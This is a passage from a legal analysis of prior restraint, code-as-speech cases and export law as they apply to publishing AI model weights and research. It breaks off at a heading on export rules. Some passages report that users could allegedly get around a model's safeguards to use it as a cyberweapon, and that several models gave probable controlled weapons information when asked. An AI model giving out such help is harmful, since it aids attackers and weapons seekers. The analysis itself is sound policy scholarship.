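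That law was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, or on the use of such material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition applies no matter who produced the information, so weapons design information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The newspaper column *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), published during the case, explained that the theory requires neither a leak nor an official decision to classify anything, only that the information fits the definition and the person publishing it has the required knowledge. Under the section that the government used against the magazine, the publisher had to have reason to believe that the data would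 be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Another section lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

### What the experts swore

Both sides argued the case through sworn statements. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist and Nobel laureate, swore for the government that the article described the essential design of a hydrogen bomb and that its concepts did not appear in the public literature. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance swore that publication would spread such weapons and do irreparable damage to national security, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore that it would substantially increase the risk of their spread. In the Pentagon Papers case in 1971, Harlan had wanted to hear from the holders of these two offices.

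The magazine recruited its own physicists as witnesses, several of them from national laboratories. It printed excerpts from both sides' statements as *The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979). Its witnesses swore that a competent physicist could reach the same ideas from public sources, and some pointed to an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb. Five of these witnesses could not legally read Morland's article. Two had refused security clearances on principle, and the Justice Department had not granted clearances to the other three in time for the hearing. Some of the other witnesses did have clearances, but the government kept much of what they wrote out of the public record. The defence therefore had to argue that the information was already available without being able to describe it openly.

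Judge Robert Warren considered appointing an independent panel of experts but decided against it because he thought it would only add more opinions. In an AI case, too, a judge without technical training would probably face eminent experts who contradicted each other, while the government decided who could see the evidence.

### Judge Warren's injunction

Warren temporarily stopped publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he wrote that he believed he was the first American judge to restrain a publication in this way. He rejected the government's more dramatic claims, finding that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide because making a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by steering it away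 from dead ends. To show how much one idea can matter, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage its rights, though a court could correct the error later, while wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He concluded that publishing the technical passages was like publishing troop movements in wartime, which brought it within Hughes's exception. He also found that the government had met Stewart's test. He saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

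Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a chair with legal experience. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the parties to settle out of court, warning that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The mediation did not happen, and Warren issued the injunction the same day.

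The ruling is weakest where it moves from "could" to "will". In his formal findings, Warren wrote that publication "could" materially shorten the time some countries needed to build the weapon. Four findings later he wrote that it "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", and nothing in between supports that change. Brennan had insisted that judges may not restrain the press on surmise or conjecture, and the claim that an unnamed country might save time seems to be conjecture.

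The ruling rests mainly on the disparity of risk, and this part of the opinion should worry AI companies most. A judge who reasons this way can ban publication at almost any probability of harm, if the harm is severe enough. Many warnings about advanced AI describe a loss that may be unlikely but would be enormous and permanent. The same reasoning would also let a judge suppress a great deal of ordinary biology and computer security research. Warren avoided that problem because his case concerned one article about one weapon.

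### How the secret got out

In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a government report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf at the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified that report and a second one by mistake. In June the government agreed that the second report revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

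In a second ruling on 15 June 1979, he refused to lift the injunction. He adopted an appeals court's rule that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure, and held that disclosure by official mistake did not count. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist had read the reports, and treated that uncertainty as a reason to keep the injunction. He dismissed newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculative and incomplete. Under this approach, the government can keep a ban in force even after the material has sat on a public shelf for years, if nobody can prove that an adversary found it.

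The magazine appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit set a hearing for September. In August an enthusiast named Chuck Hansen sent an open letter to a senator with his own guesses about how the bomb worked. Morland says the letter contained obvious errors. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published it, and the government dropped the case. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without deciding whether Warren had been right. *The Progressive* printed the article unchanged in its November issue.

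A month later the magazine ran a full page of corrections. Some of the passages the government had fought to suppress were wrong, and Morland learned part of the right answer from the censored court papers. Government lawyers had to describe the secret to defend it, and the case drew reporters and amateurs to a subject few people had been thinking about.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc.* that Warren's opinion still provides a precedent for judges. However, other judges do not have to follow it, and no higher court reviewed it. The magazine eventually won, but a formally temporary order delayed publication by more than half a year. A similar delay would harm an AI developer more, because newer models would probably overtake the one it could not release.

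### What separates the two cases

Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers ruling did not control his case. The Pentagon Papers covered events three to twenty years in the past, the government had shown no real harm from publishing them beyond embarrassment, and his own case involved a specific statute, which he called the most vital difference.

The second reason misdescribes the 1971 opinions, because Stewart and White both expected real harm and voted for the newspapers anyway. The cases do differ in the scale of the harm, since nothing in the Vietnam history could have helped anyone build a weapon that destroys a city. The government would have a much better chance of blocking publication of information that could help kill very large numbers of people than of information that would damage diplomacy, or even a military campaign.

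The statute matters, but less than Warren suggested. White and Marshall had both relied on the lack of a statute in the Pentagon Papers case, and Marshall had listed the Atomic Energy Act among the laws under which Congress does punish disclosure. A clear act of Congress would therefore remove one objection to the three sample rules, but not the First Amendment objection. In *Near*, Minnesota had a specific statute that provided for an injunction, and the Supreme Court struck it down. Warren also wrote that he would have issued the injunction against the hydrogen bomb article without any statute.

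Warren's argument about technical content was stronger. The Vietnam history showed citizens what their government had done, and the strongest reasons for a free press apply to that kind of information. Voters can debate nuclear weapons without knowing how to build them. A judge might likewise think a detailed training recipe adds little to public debate about AI. Findings about what a model can do are much more like the Vietnam history, because people need them to judge whether companies and officials are handling the technology well.

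The last difference is secrecy, which mattered in both cases. White noted in 1971 that the newspapers had already started publishing and that many unauthorised people had the documents, so he doubted an injunction would do any good. In 1979 the government dropped its case after someone else printed a rough version. AI developers often arrive at similar methods independently, and a court order binds only the people it names, so the government has a better case for restricting a method that only one company knows.

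### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act is sound policy. Some history supports them by showing that withholding a single technical result can slow a rival down. Around 1940, before the government imposed any secrecy, physicists who feared a German bomb held back several of their own results, including one on how well graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

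But Mark and Scher expect a court to treat enforcement of such a scheme as a classic prior restraint. Labelling research secret restrains nobody outside the government until officials try to stop someone from publishing it. The Vietnam study was already classified in 1971, and the government still had to go to court and prove its case. Mark and Scher count *Progressive* as the only ruling that directly addresses information born secret, and they don't think it establishes that speculative risks, even existential ones, can justify a ban. They conclude that a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence. The government had direct proof of what nuclear weapons could do, but in September 2025 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

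This comparison is slightly off, because the experts in 1979 disagreed about whether the article would help anyone build a hydrogen bomb, not about whether the bomb could destroy a city. In an AI case, the government would probably have to prove both that a certain kind of model can do catastrophic harm and that a particular paper would bring such a model into the wrong hands sooner. Tests on existing models could supply evidence of the first. The second would be harder to prove under the data rule, because someone would have to read the paper, obtain the computing power, train a model successfully and then misuse it. Government lawyers would cite Warren's French physicists, whose work was held back by one missing idea. That argument is plausible for a real breakthrough, but much less so for a rule that lists whole categories of datasets and methods, most of which rivals already know.

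### A model that can reproduce weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act might already reach some AI models. In 1979 the government argued that information from public sources can become secret when somebody collects and synthesises it, which is roughly what a language model does with its training text. If a model described a nuclear weapon's design correctly and in detail, the description would probably be Restricted Data as Warren read the Act, even though no official wrote it and nobody stole it.

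It is less clear whether the Act would stop a developer from posting the model's weights. The Act punishes anyone who "communicates, transmits or discloses" Restricted Data, and Warren held that this covers printing it in a magazine. A developer could reply that a file of numbers discloses nothing until someone runs the model and asks the right question. The government could answer that a reel of film also shows nothing until someone projects it. It is not obvious which argument a judge would accept.

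The developer must also have reason to believe that the data will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A company that never tested its model for weapons knowledge might lack that belief, which gives companies an incentive not to test. Testing is also difficult because only people with access to the real designs can tell whether a model's answers are correct. A company that asks the Energy Department to check them is in much the same position as Samuel Day, whose request for a technical review led to the lawsuit. If officials object to some answers but not others, they also reveal which ones are right.

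Not every model that can discuss hydrogen bombs would break the law. Warren distinguished accurate, comprehensive descriptions from scattered and speculative ones. Since 1979, newspapers and campaign groups have published illustrated explanations of the bomb, and a model that repeats them adds little to what a library offers. The government would need to identify something that the model describes correctly and the public literature does not.

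Even if the Act applies, it covers only nuclear information, so the government could not use it against a model that can design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or to enforce the weight rule as a whole. An injunction would also have to be broader than Warren's, which he could confine to the technical passages, leaving the magazine free to publish the rest of the article. Nobody can cut passages out of a weights file in the same way, so the order would block the entire model, including everything harmless that it can write. A judge would want to know why the developer could not remove the weapons material from the training data, or retrain the model, before releasing it.

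## The view that model weights are tools and not speech: the computer code cases

The presumption against prior restraint protects only speech, and publishing model weights, which are files of numbers, may not count as speech. If it does not, officials defending the weight rule would not have to meet the Pentagon Papers test, and a judge would have little need to defer to them about the danger. Lawyers on both sides cite the same few cases, about people who wanted to share encryption programs, a tool for unlocking DVDs, or files for 3D-printing a gun.

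### Rozenshtein's argument

Rozenshtein wrote his article in April 2024, while NTIA was preparing its report on open models. A group led by CDT and Mozilla had warned the agency that courts might treat export controls on weights as a burden on speech, citing rulings that protect source code. Rozenshtein thinks the group misread those rulings, and that they establish only that code can also be speech. In his view, whether a particular piece of code is speech depends on whether people use it much as they use ordinary language, or scientific and musical notation, and on whether that use outweighs its use as a tool.

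He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, a law professor, to explain why code is not speech merely because it conveys information. If you design a new padlock, a friend will learn more about it by taking it apart than by reading your description. The same is true of everything else. A demonstration would also teach someone more about robbing a bank than a description would. If conveying information about itself made a thing speech, the First Amendment would apply to every object and every act.

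On this view, the line between speech and non-speech is blurry, but weights fall well on the non-speech side. People use them mainly to run a model on some input, a process called inference, and hardly ever to communicate with each other. Even experts could not practically converse through lists of billions of numbers.

Scientists publish data that nobody can read by eye, such as the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer, and Rozenshtein considers whether model weights are comparable. He accepts that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training data, but argues that people mostly use them as part of a computer's instructions and not as a description of the world. This is the least convincing step in his argument. Most weather readings also go straight into forecasting programs, and it would be odd if the government could ban their publication without raising any First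 Amendment question.

He concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though nobody reads the object code on the disc, because a ban would stop people from playing. He also concedes that a limit on weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use a model. He replies that most users rely on closed models or reach a model through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. That is a fair answer for someone who wants help with a letter, but not for people who want to run a model privately or retrain it, who are the users the limit would stop.

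Rozenshtein also concedes that the First Amendment would apply if somebody posted weights to protest AI regulation. The government would still win if the restriction passed intermediate scrutiny, the test from the draft-card case. Rozenshtein generally supports open models, and his argument is about what the Constitution requires, not what Congress should do.

Mark and Scher agree with him about weights but distinguish them from the algorithms used in training and inference. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects those algorithms because engineers write them in code that other people can read, whereas nobody discusses trillions of parameters one at a time. They compare a model to a skyscraper. Its plans communicate ideas among architects, engineers and masons, but the First Amendment does not protect its elevator shafts and fire exits.

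Mark and Scher also describe how a critic might object to this comparison. A builder can tell a tower's decoration from its foundations, but the working parts of a language model are the same parts that produce its sentences. They respond that developing a model is not an expressive activity "under the hood". This response covers how engineers make a model but not the fact that the finished model writes. If their distinction holds, the government could defend the weight rule as a regulation of conduct but would still have to justify the data rule as a restriction on speech.

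### Encryption in print and on disk

In the 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. In February 1994, Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code for several encryption methods. The department answered that it had no jurisdiction over the book. In March he asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article" that needed a licence. Karn lost two appeals inside the department and sued.

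In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, the trial judge, Richey (1996), ruled for the government without deciding whether the code was speech. Congress had barred judges from reviewing what officials put on the munitions list, so he dismissed the claim that it was arbitrary to treat the book and the disk differently. The bar did not extend to constitutional claims, and for those he assumed that the First Amendment covered the code and the programmer's comments in it. He called the control content-neutral because officials feared that foreign intelligence targets would encrypt their messages, regardless of any ideas the code expressed, and he applied the draft-card test.

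Karn argued that the control achieved nothing, since foreigners could already get the same methods from the book or the internet, and the National Security Agency could break some of them anyway. Richey replied that this was a dispute over the President's foreign policy, which he would not examine. He also declined to weigh the harm to speech against the harm to security, because he would have had to examine the security harm. The government therefore won because the court deferred to it almost totally on the facts, and it did not need the argument that a disk is only a tool.

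Richey did explain why officials could reasonably treat the two formats differently. Karn admitted that using the printed code would take more time and effort, since someone would have to type or scan it first. The gap is much larger for weights. At 500 numbers to a page, a fairly small model with seven billion weights would fill 14 million pages. Richey also noted that Karn could still spread information about cryptography by any means other than source code on disk. A government lawyer could make the same point about a developer who remains free to publish papers and training code, but not if the data rule were also in force.

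Karn appealed, but in 1996 the President moved control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The appeals court sent the case back the next year, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted when it took up the case again. Richey's opinion carries little weight as a precedent because it is a trial judge's ruling on rules that soon changed.

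Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge was more successful. As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and two programs. The State Department refused him permission to publish the paper or the programs. The trial court held that both were speech, and added that even object code, the 1s and 0s into which a compiler translates a program, was a protected language.

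In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Programmers write source code for people to read as well as for machines, and the evidence showed that cryptographers used it to state hypotheses exactly, test them, and check each other's work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code because the record had no evidence about how anyone used it for expression. The dissenting judge considered encryption source code "a building tool".

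A few months after the panel issued its opinion, Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then settled and let Bernstein post his work, according to Rozenshtein, and the rehearing never took place. Courts and campaigners still cite the opinion, but it is not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. By 1997 the Commerce Department ran the export controls on encryption, and it counted posting a program online as exporting it unless the site kept foreigners out. The department told him that the controls covered four of his five programs. He could send a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code abroad, but he would need a licence to send the same chapter in electronic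 form.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, agreed with Junger that the First Amendment protects source code, even though the code also runs a machine. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for a restriction, and that the government must then show that the harms it fears "are real, not merely conjectural". Martin accepted that national security could outweigh speech but found that the record did not settle whether it did in this case. He sent the case back to the trial court because the Commerce Department had just amended its rules.

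A developer would therefore want to cite *Junger* for two propositions, but the one about proof is weaker now. Ten years after *Junger*, in the material-support case, the Supreme Court accepted an unproven prediction of harm under a stricter test than the one Martin called for.

### Speaking to a computer, a user or a programmer

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) had nothing to do with national security. A federal copyright law forbids distributing tools that defeat digital locks. The defendant had posted the source and object code of a program that unlocked DVDs, and he raised the First Amendment as a defence. The best guide to the Second Circuit's opinion is a later judge who had to decide what it meant, Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. She explains that the New York court sorted code by its audience:

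- A programmer who gives instructions to a computer is never engaging in speech.
- A programmer who communicates with the user of a program may be, depending on whether the message engages the user's mind or will. Having to click a button is not enough.
- A programmer who communicates with another programmer presumably is, even in object code, because a skilled person can understand it.

The DVD program fell into the last group, so the First Amendment covered it, but the Second Circuit still ruled against the defendant. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because the law targeted the program's ability to make a computer decrypt a film, which the judges did not regard as speech.

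A developer who persuades a court that weights are speech could lose in the same way. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld a ban on publication to protect copyright, and the government has a more serious reason to restrict a model that can attack computer networks. But *Corley* is also the most useful of the older rulings for a developer arguing that the First Amendment covers weights, since it is hard to say that a researcher can read object code but can't read weights with the right software.

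### The Third Circuit's test

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. One of them is for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company if it kept publishing such files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November New Jersey made it a crime to distribute, to anyone in the state without a manufacturer's licence, digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun. The company resumed online distribution in 2020, with a screening system that blocks unlicensed New Jersey residents and people outside the United States.

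The company also sued, and in February 2026 three judges of the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of its complaint. The company had argued that all computer code is protected expression. Judge Krause agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that a court cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Whoever claims First Amendment protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that involves communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

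The company had cited *Junger*, which compared code to sheet music. She thought the comparison failed because a score has no purely functional use, and writing one down cannot by itself make something inexpressive happen. She cited Kerr's bank robber, and added that legislators may ban ransomware without violating the freedom of expression of the people who write it. The company also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Supreme Court remarked that creating and sharing information is speech, but she read that remark as unnecessary to the decision. She thought aeronautical charts were a closer parallel. Courts have held that a chart resembles a compass more than a book, because pilots rely on it as a tool.

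In place of a general rule, Krause listed what a court should examine:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code
- how the people who write or use the code interact with it in context
- who is communicating through the code, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- whether the code serves to perform a function, to express an idea, or both
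- what the code communicates, if anything

The company's complaint gave too little detail on any of these. It listed file formats and described "files concerning" the Liberator without explaining what was in them, so the judges could not tell whether a file held printing instructions or a history of the pistol, which the New Jersey law would not cover. To show that the files were expressive, the company asserted that they conveyed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", which Krause treated as a conclusion without supporting facts. The trial judge had told the company what was missing and offered it a chance to amend, but it chose to appeal instead, so the dismissal is final.

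The Third Circuit left open whether the First Amendment protects gun files. Von Sohsten points out in *Is Code Protected Speech?* that no federal court has settled that question, and the Fifth Circuit also avoided it in 2016. Judge Krause noted that design files may not fit the division between source and object code, and left the analysis of their properties for another case.

New Jersey, which has no role in foreign policy and offered no intelligence assessments, won without any national security deference. It did not have to prove that a printed gun had hurt anyone, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint looks at the plaintiff's allegations. If the federal government defended the weight rule the same way, it might never have to show a court its evidence about a model, classified or otherwise.

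The ruling's treatment of vagueness would also help officials who wrote such a rule. The company argued that "may be used" was too vague because a file that one programmer can use is useless to another. Krause answered that the law depends on what a file can do, which is a question of fact, and not on the skill of the person who has it. A rule that defined dangerous weights by measured capability could rely on the same answer if the measurement was reasonably clear.

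### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third Circuit considered function at the wrong stage. The Supreme Court treats incitement and true threats as speech, despite the harm they do, and then asks whether the government may punish them. They say courts should analyze code in the same order, and that the five-part inquiry forces a plaintiff to write something like an expert report before a case has properly begun. They add that a Florida trial court adopted the inquiry two weeks after the ruling and refused temporary relief to another publisher.

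Blackman and Flores describe an open conflict with *Junger*, and Krause did explicitly reject that ruling's reasoning. The conflict may be narrower than they suggest, because Martin was writing in *Junger* about source code, which people can read. The Sixth Circuit has not said that every file a computer can process is speech, and its rule would not automatically cover weights. Blackman and Flores also discuss *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit described writing code as protected speech, but they acknowledge that the government had conceded First Amendment coverage in that case.

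The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), number 26-184, records the petition on 10 August. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. On 24 September, before the justices' scheduled conference on the case, the Court asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of early December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

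Even if it does, the justices may not reach the question about code. The petition also asks whether the New Jersey court should have returned the case to Texas, where the company first sued, after the Fifth Circuit held the transfer unlawful. A ruling on that issue alone could send the dispute back to Texas and leave the law on code as it is. Blackman and Flores call the case an ideal vehicle because the Court could decide the legal rule without disputed facts, but the complaint is thin, and the justices might prefer a case in which a party has explained what the files contain.

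### Applying the test to weights

Weights are neither source code nor object code. A weights file contains no commands, and a separate program has to load the numbers and multiply them with the user's input. A developer could argue that weights are therefore data, but Defense Distributed made a similar claim when it called its files "mere information stores" that do not execute themselves, and the claim failed. The developer would do better to argue that the older categories did not anticipate weights files or design files, and that a judge has to look at how people use the weights.

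Most people who download weights want to run them, and on that evidence a court would probably side with the government. A user who types a question and reads the reply learns nothing from the numbers themselves. In the terms of *Corley*, the weights are addressed to a computer. The user does read the model's answers, and Rozenshtein's video game example shows how a developer could base a claim on that, but the claim would concern the right to use a model and read its output. A judge could accept that claim without accepting that the weights are speech.

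Researchers use weights differently. They compare the weights of two models to see what further training changed, switch off parts of a network to find out what those parts do, and retrain a model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. They then post the altered weights so that others can check their results. A company's website or API does not allow most of this. For researchers, weights are closer to a laboratory's published data than to a tool. When they share weights, one programmer is sending them to another, the kind of exchange that the Second Circuit presumed to be speech.

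The government has a good reply in Kerr's padlock analogy. Taking a lock apart is also research, but nobody thinks locksmiths have a First Amendment right to sell a lock that the law forbids. The developer would have to show that weights convey something beyond how they themselves work. It could point out that weights record what a training method achieved, so scientists can use them to test a paper's claims. The evidence in *Bernstein* showed that cryptographers used source code for much the same purpose. But a cryptographer can read source code and follow the idea. Mark and Scher note that the researchers who study the insides of models still largely don't understand how they work, and a judge may wonder what weights communicate if experts cannot say.

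That answer is also incomplete. Astronomers published measurements for centuries before anyone could explain them, and a reader who needs an instrument to understand something can still understand it. Rozenshtein acknowledges that sophisticated computational analysis can extract some meaning from weights. As analytical tools improve, this part of his argument will weaken, though his point about primary use will not.

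What the model produces might matter too. Unlike a gun file, which produces a gun, a language model produces words when it is run. Krause distinguished music from code because playing a score is always expressive, and a developer could argue that a model that only writes is more like a score. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a 2024 social media case that Blackman and Flores cite, thought an algorithm might carry out its makers' expressive choices, and developers do choose what a model will and won't write. The argument is much weaker for a model that operates software by itself, because its output may be a series of commands to other machines. Such a model is also the most likely target of the weight rule.

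Under current law, the government probably has the stronger argument about an ordinary commercial release. First Amendment coverage is a real possibility for weights that a research group shares as part of its findings, especially outside the Third Circuit.

### What a developer would have to plead

Defense Distributed lost partly because it insisted that all its files were speech and gave few details. A developer challenging the weight rule would want to put the following in its complaint:

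- Which files the rule covers. A release usually includes weights, configuration files, source code and a written description, and the description is plainly speech that the rule may not touch.
- How a person examines the weights, with what software, and what that person can find out.
- Who has downloaded earlier releases, with named researchers, the papers they wrote, and the results they could not have obtained through an API.
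- Why the developer is releasing this model. A paper that presents the weights as evidence for a claim would help, and a marketing plan would not.
- What the weights convey to a trained reader, in specific terms, apart from the fact that they work.

Even a good complaint might win coverage only for the releases it describes. Krause asked about the particular use that a law burdens, so a university that posts weights saved at intervals during training, so that others can study how abilities develop, has a better claim than a company posting its newest product. The government could exploit this by exempting sharing among researchers when it drafts the rule. A challenger would then find it harder to argue that the rule burdens expression, because the uses still restricted would mostly consist of running the model. But officials would have to decide who counts as a researcher, and the people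 they excluded would have a new reason to sue.

Until the Supreme Court settles the question, it will matter where a developer sues. Developers can usually sue a federal agency in their home district. In Pennsylvania, New Jersey or Delaware, a developer would have to satisfy the Third Circuit's inquiry. In Ohio or Michigan, it could argue that under *Junger* a court considers function only when the government has to justify the rule. In California, where many AI developers have their headquarters, judges can follow either approach because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn.

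## The view that agencies lack the power: export law and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A judge does not have to decide whether model weights are speech if no statute lets the agency restrict them. Courts generally prefer to decide cases on statutory rather than constitutional grounds. Congress has given no agency a general power to license AI models or papers about them, so officials who want that power have to find it in older laws, mainly export laws, which make large exceptions for published information. Thorlin (2026) thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models (*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*).

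The Commerce Department stretched export law further than ever before in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. The order lasted 18 days. It did not restrict publication, but it raised most of the statutory questions that a restriction on publishing would.

### How export law treats information

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department runs a separate system for weapons.

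An export can consist solely of information. The regulations cover "technology", which BIS's *Emerging Technologies* defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so an engineer who emails a drawing abroad may need a licence. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign for this purpose. Just Security's article on model outputs gives the example of a company that might need no licence to send a document to a Canadian in Canada, but need one to show it to a South African colleague in its own American office.

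A release happens when a foreign national inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in conversation or in writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, does not count as a deemed export. A foreign employee can therefore run a program even when not allowed to read its source code.

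The published exclusion generally takes technology and software outside the regulations once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. Posting them on a website open to everyone is enough. On the ordinary reading, a developer who posts a training method or a weights file has therefore published it. Export law might then stop the developer from sending the file privately to a Chinese laboratory but allow it to post the file where any laboratory could download it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and thinks export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

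The exclusion is weaker than it looks because it is a regulation, which Commerce can amend. Commerce has made exceptions to it for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files posted online that are ready for 3D printing a gun. It could try the same with model weights, although the abandoned rule on weights, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered only closed ones.

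A model's answers may not qualify as published. Just Security argues that a chatbot writes each reply for one person and can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, without tricks. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled weapons data in at least one category, though nobody tested the answers by building anything. On this reading, the company is the exporter because it decides who gets access, and being tricked by a user does not automatically excuse it from civil penalties.

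### Where the exclusion came from

The State Department's arms rules exempted published data in the 1970s, but a footnote made authors responsible for getting government approval before they published. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency wrote to a professional engineering society, warning that members who published work on cryptography might be breaking those rules. The President's science adviser took the question to the Justice Department.

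In May 1978 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that the rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists and mathematicians to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The rules contained no precise standards and gave an author no prompt way to get a judge's decision. But the office also thought that requiring review before publication might be constitutional with careful guidelines and procedural safeguards. Both the officials drafting the data rule and their opponents could therefore cite the opinion.

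The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result that year by interpreting a statute. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the government had won a conviction against a California company for giving French firms technical help with missile components without a licence. The judges worried that a broad reading of "technical data" could seriously impede scientific research and publishing. They held that the arms export law covered only data significantly and directly related to specific items on the munitions list. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a forbidden use. The judges found that the law, read this way, did not violate the First Amendment, and they ordered a new trial.

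A developer would want the same narrow reading from a modern court. Almost any training method has far more civilian uses than military ones, and someone who posts it online rarely knows how a particular reader plans to use it. But *Edler* concerned an older arms statute, and a court can read a law narrowly only where Congress has left room to do so.

The Office of Legal Counsel wrote two more opinions in July 1981, one on proposed changes to the arms rules and one on changes to Commerce's regulations. It warned that a licence requirement could apply to a technical lecture at a university, or to an engineer who discussed theory with foreign friends at home. The State Department dropped the footnote about approval in 1984. A year later President Reagan directed that the results of unclassified fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that if security required control,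 the government should classify the work.

The published exclusion is therefore largely the executive branch's solution to a constitutional problem its lawyers had identified. The Justice Department's opinions do not bind judges, and a later administration can withdraw them. They also did not stop the government from controlling the export of Karn's diskette and Bernstein's programs in the 1990s. But if Commerce narrowed the exclusion so that export controls covered published weights or training methods, challengers would lead with the department's old advice.

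### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

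The letter was an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a named transaction now needs a licence. BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers with possible links to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. BIS keeps the letters private, and they often come before a broader public rule. The June order was new in its breadth, applying to every foreign national in the world.

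*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) sets out both sides' accounts of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards. He said this could make the model work as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. A judge would probably give the government fact deference on this dispute, but the legal objections would remain even if Sacks was right about everything.

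Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that lets Commerce control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, including through interim controls.
- 15 C.F.R. 744.22, a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela.

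### Whether using a model is an export

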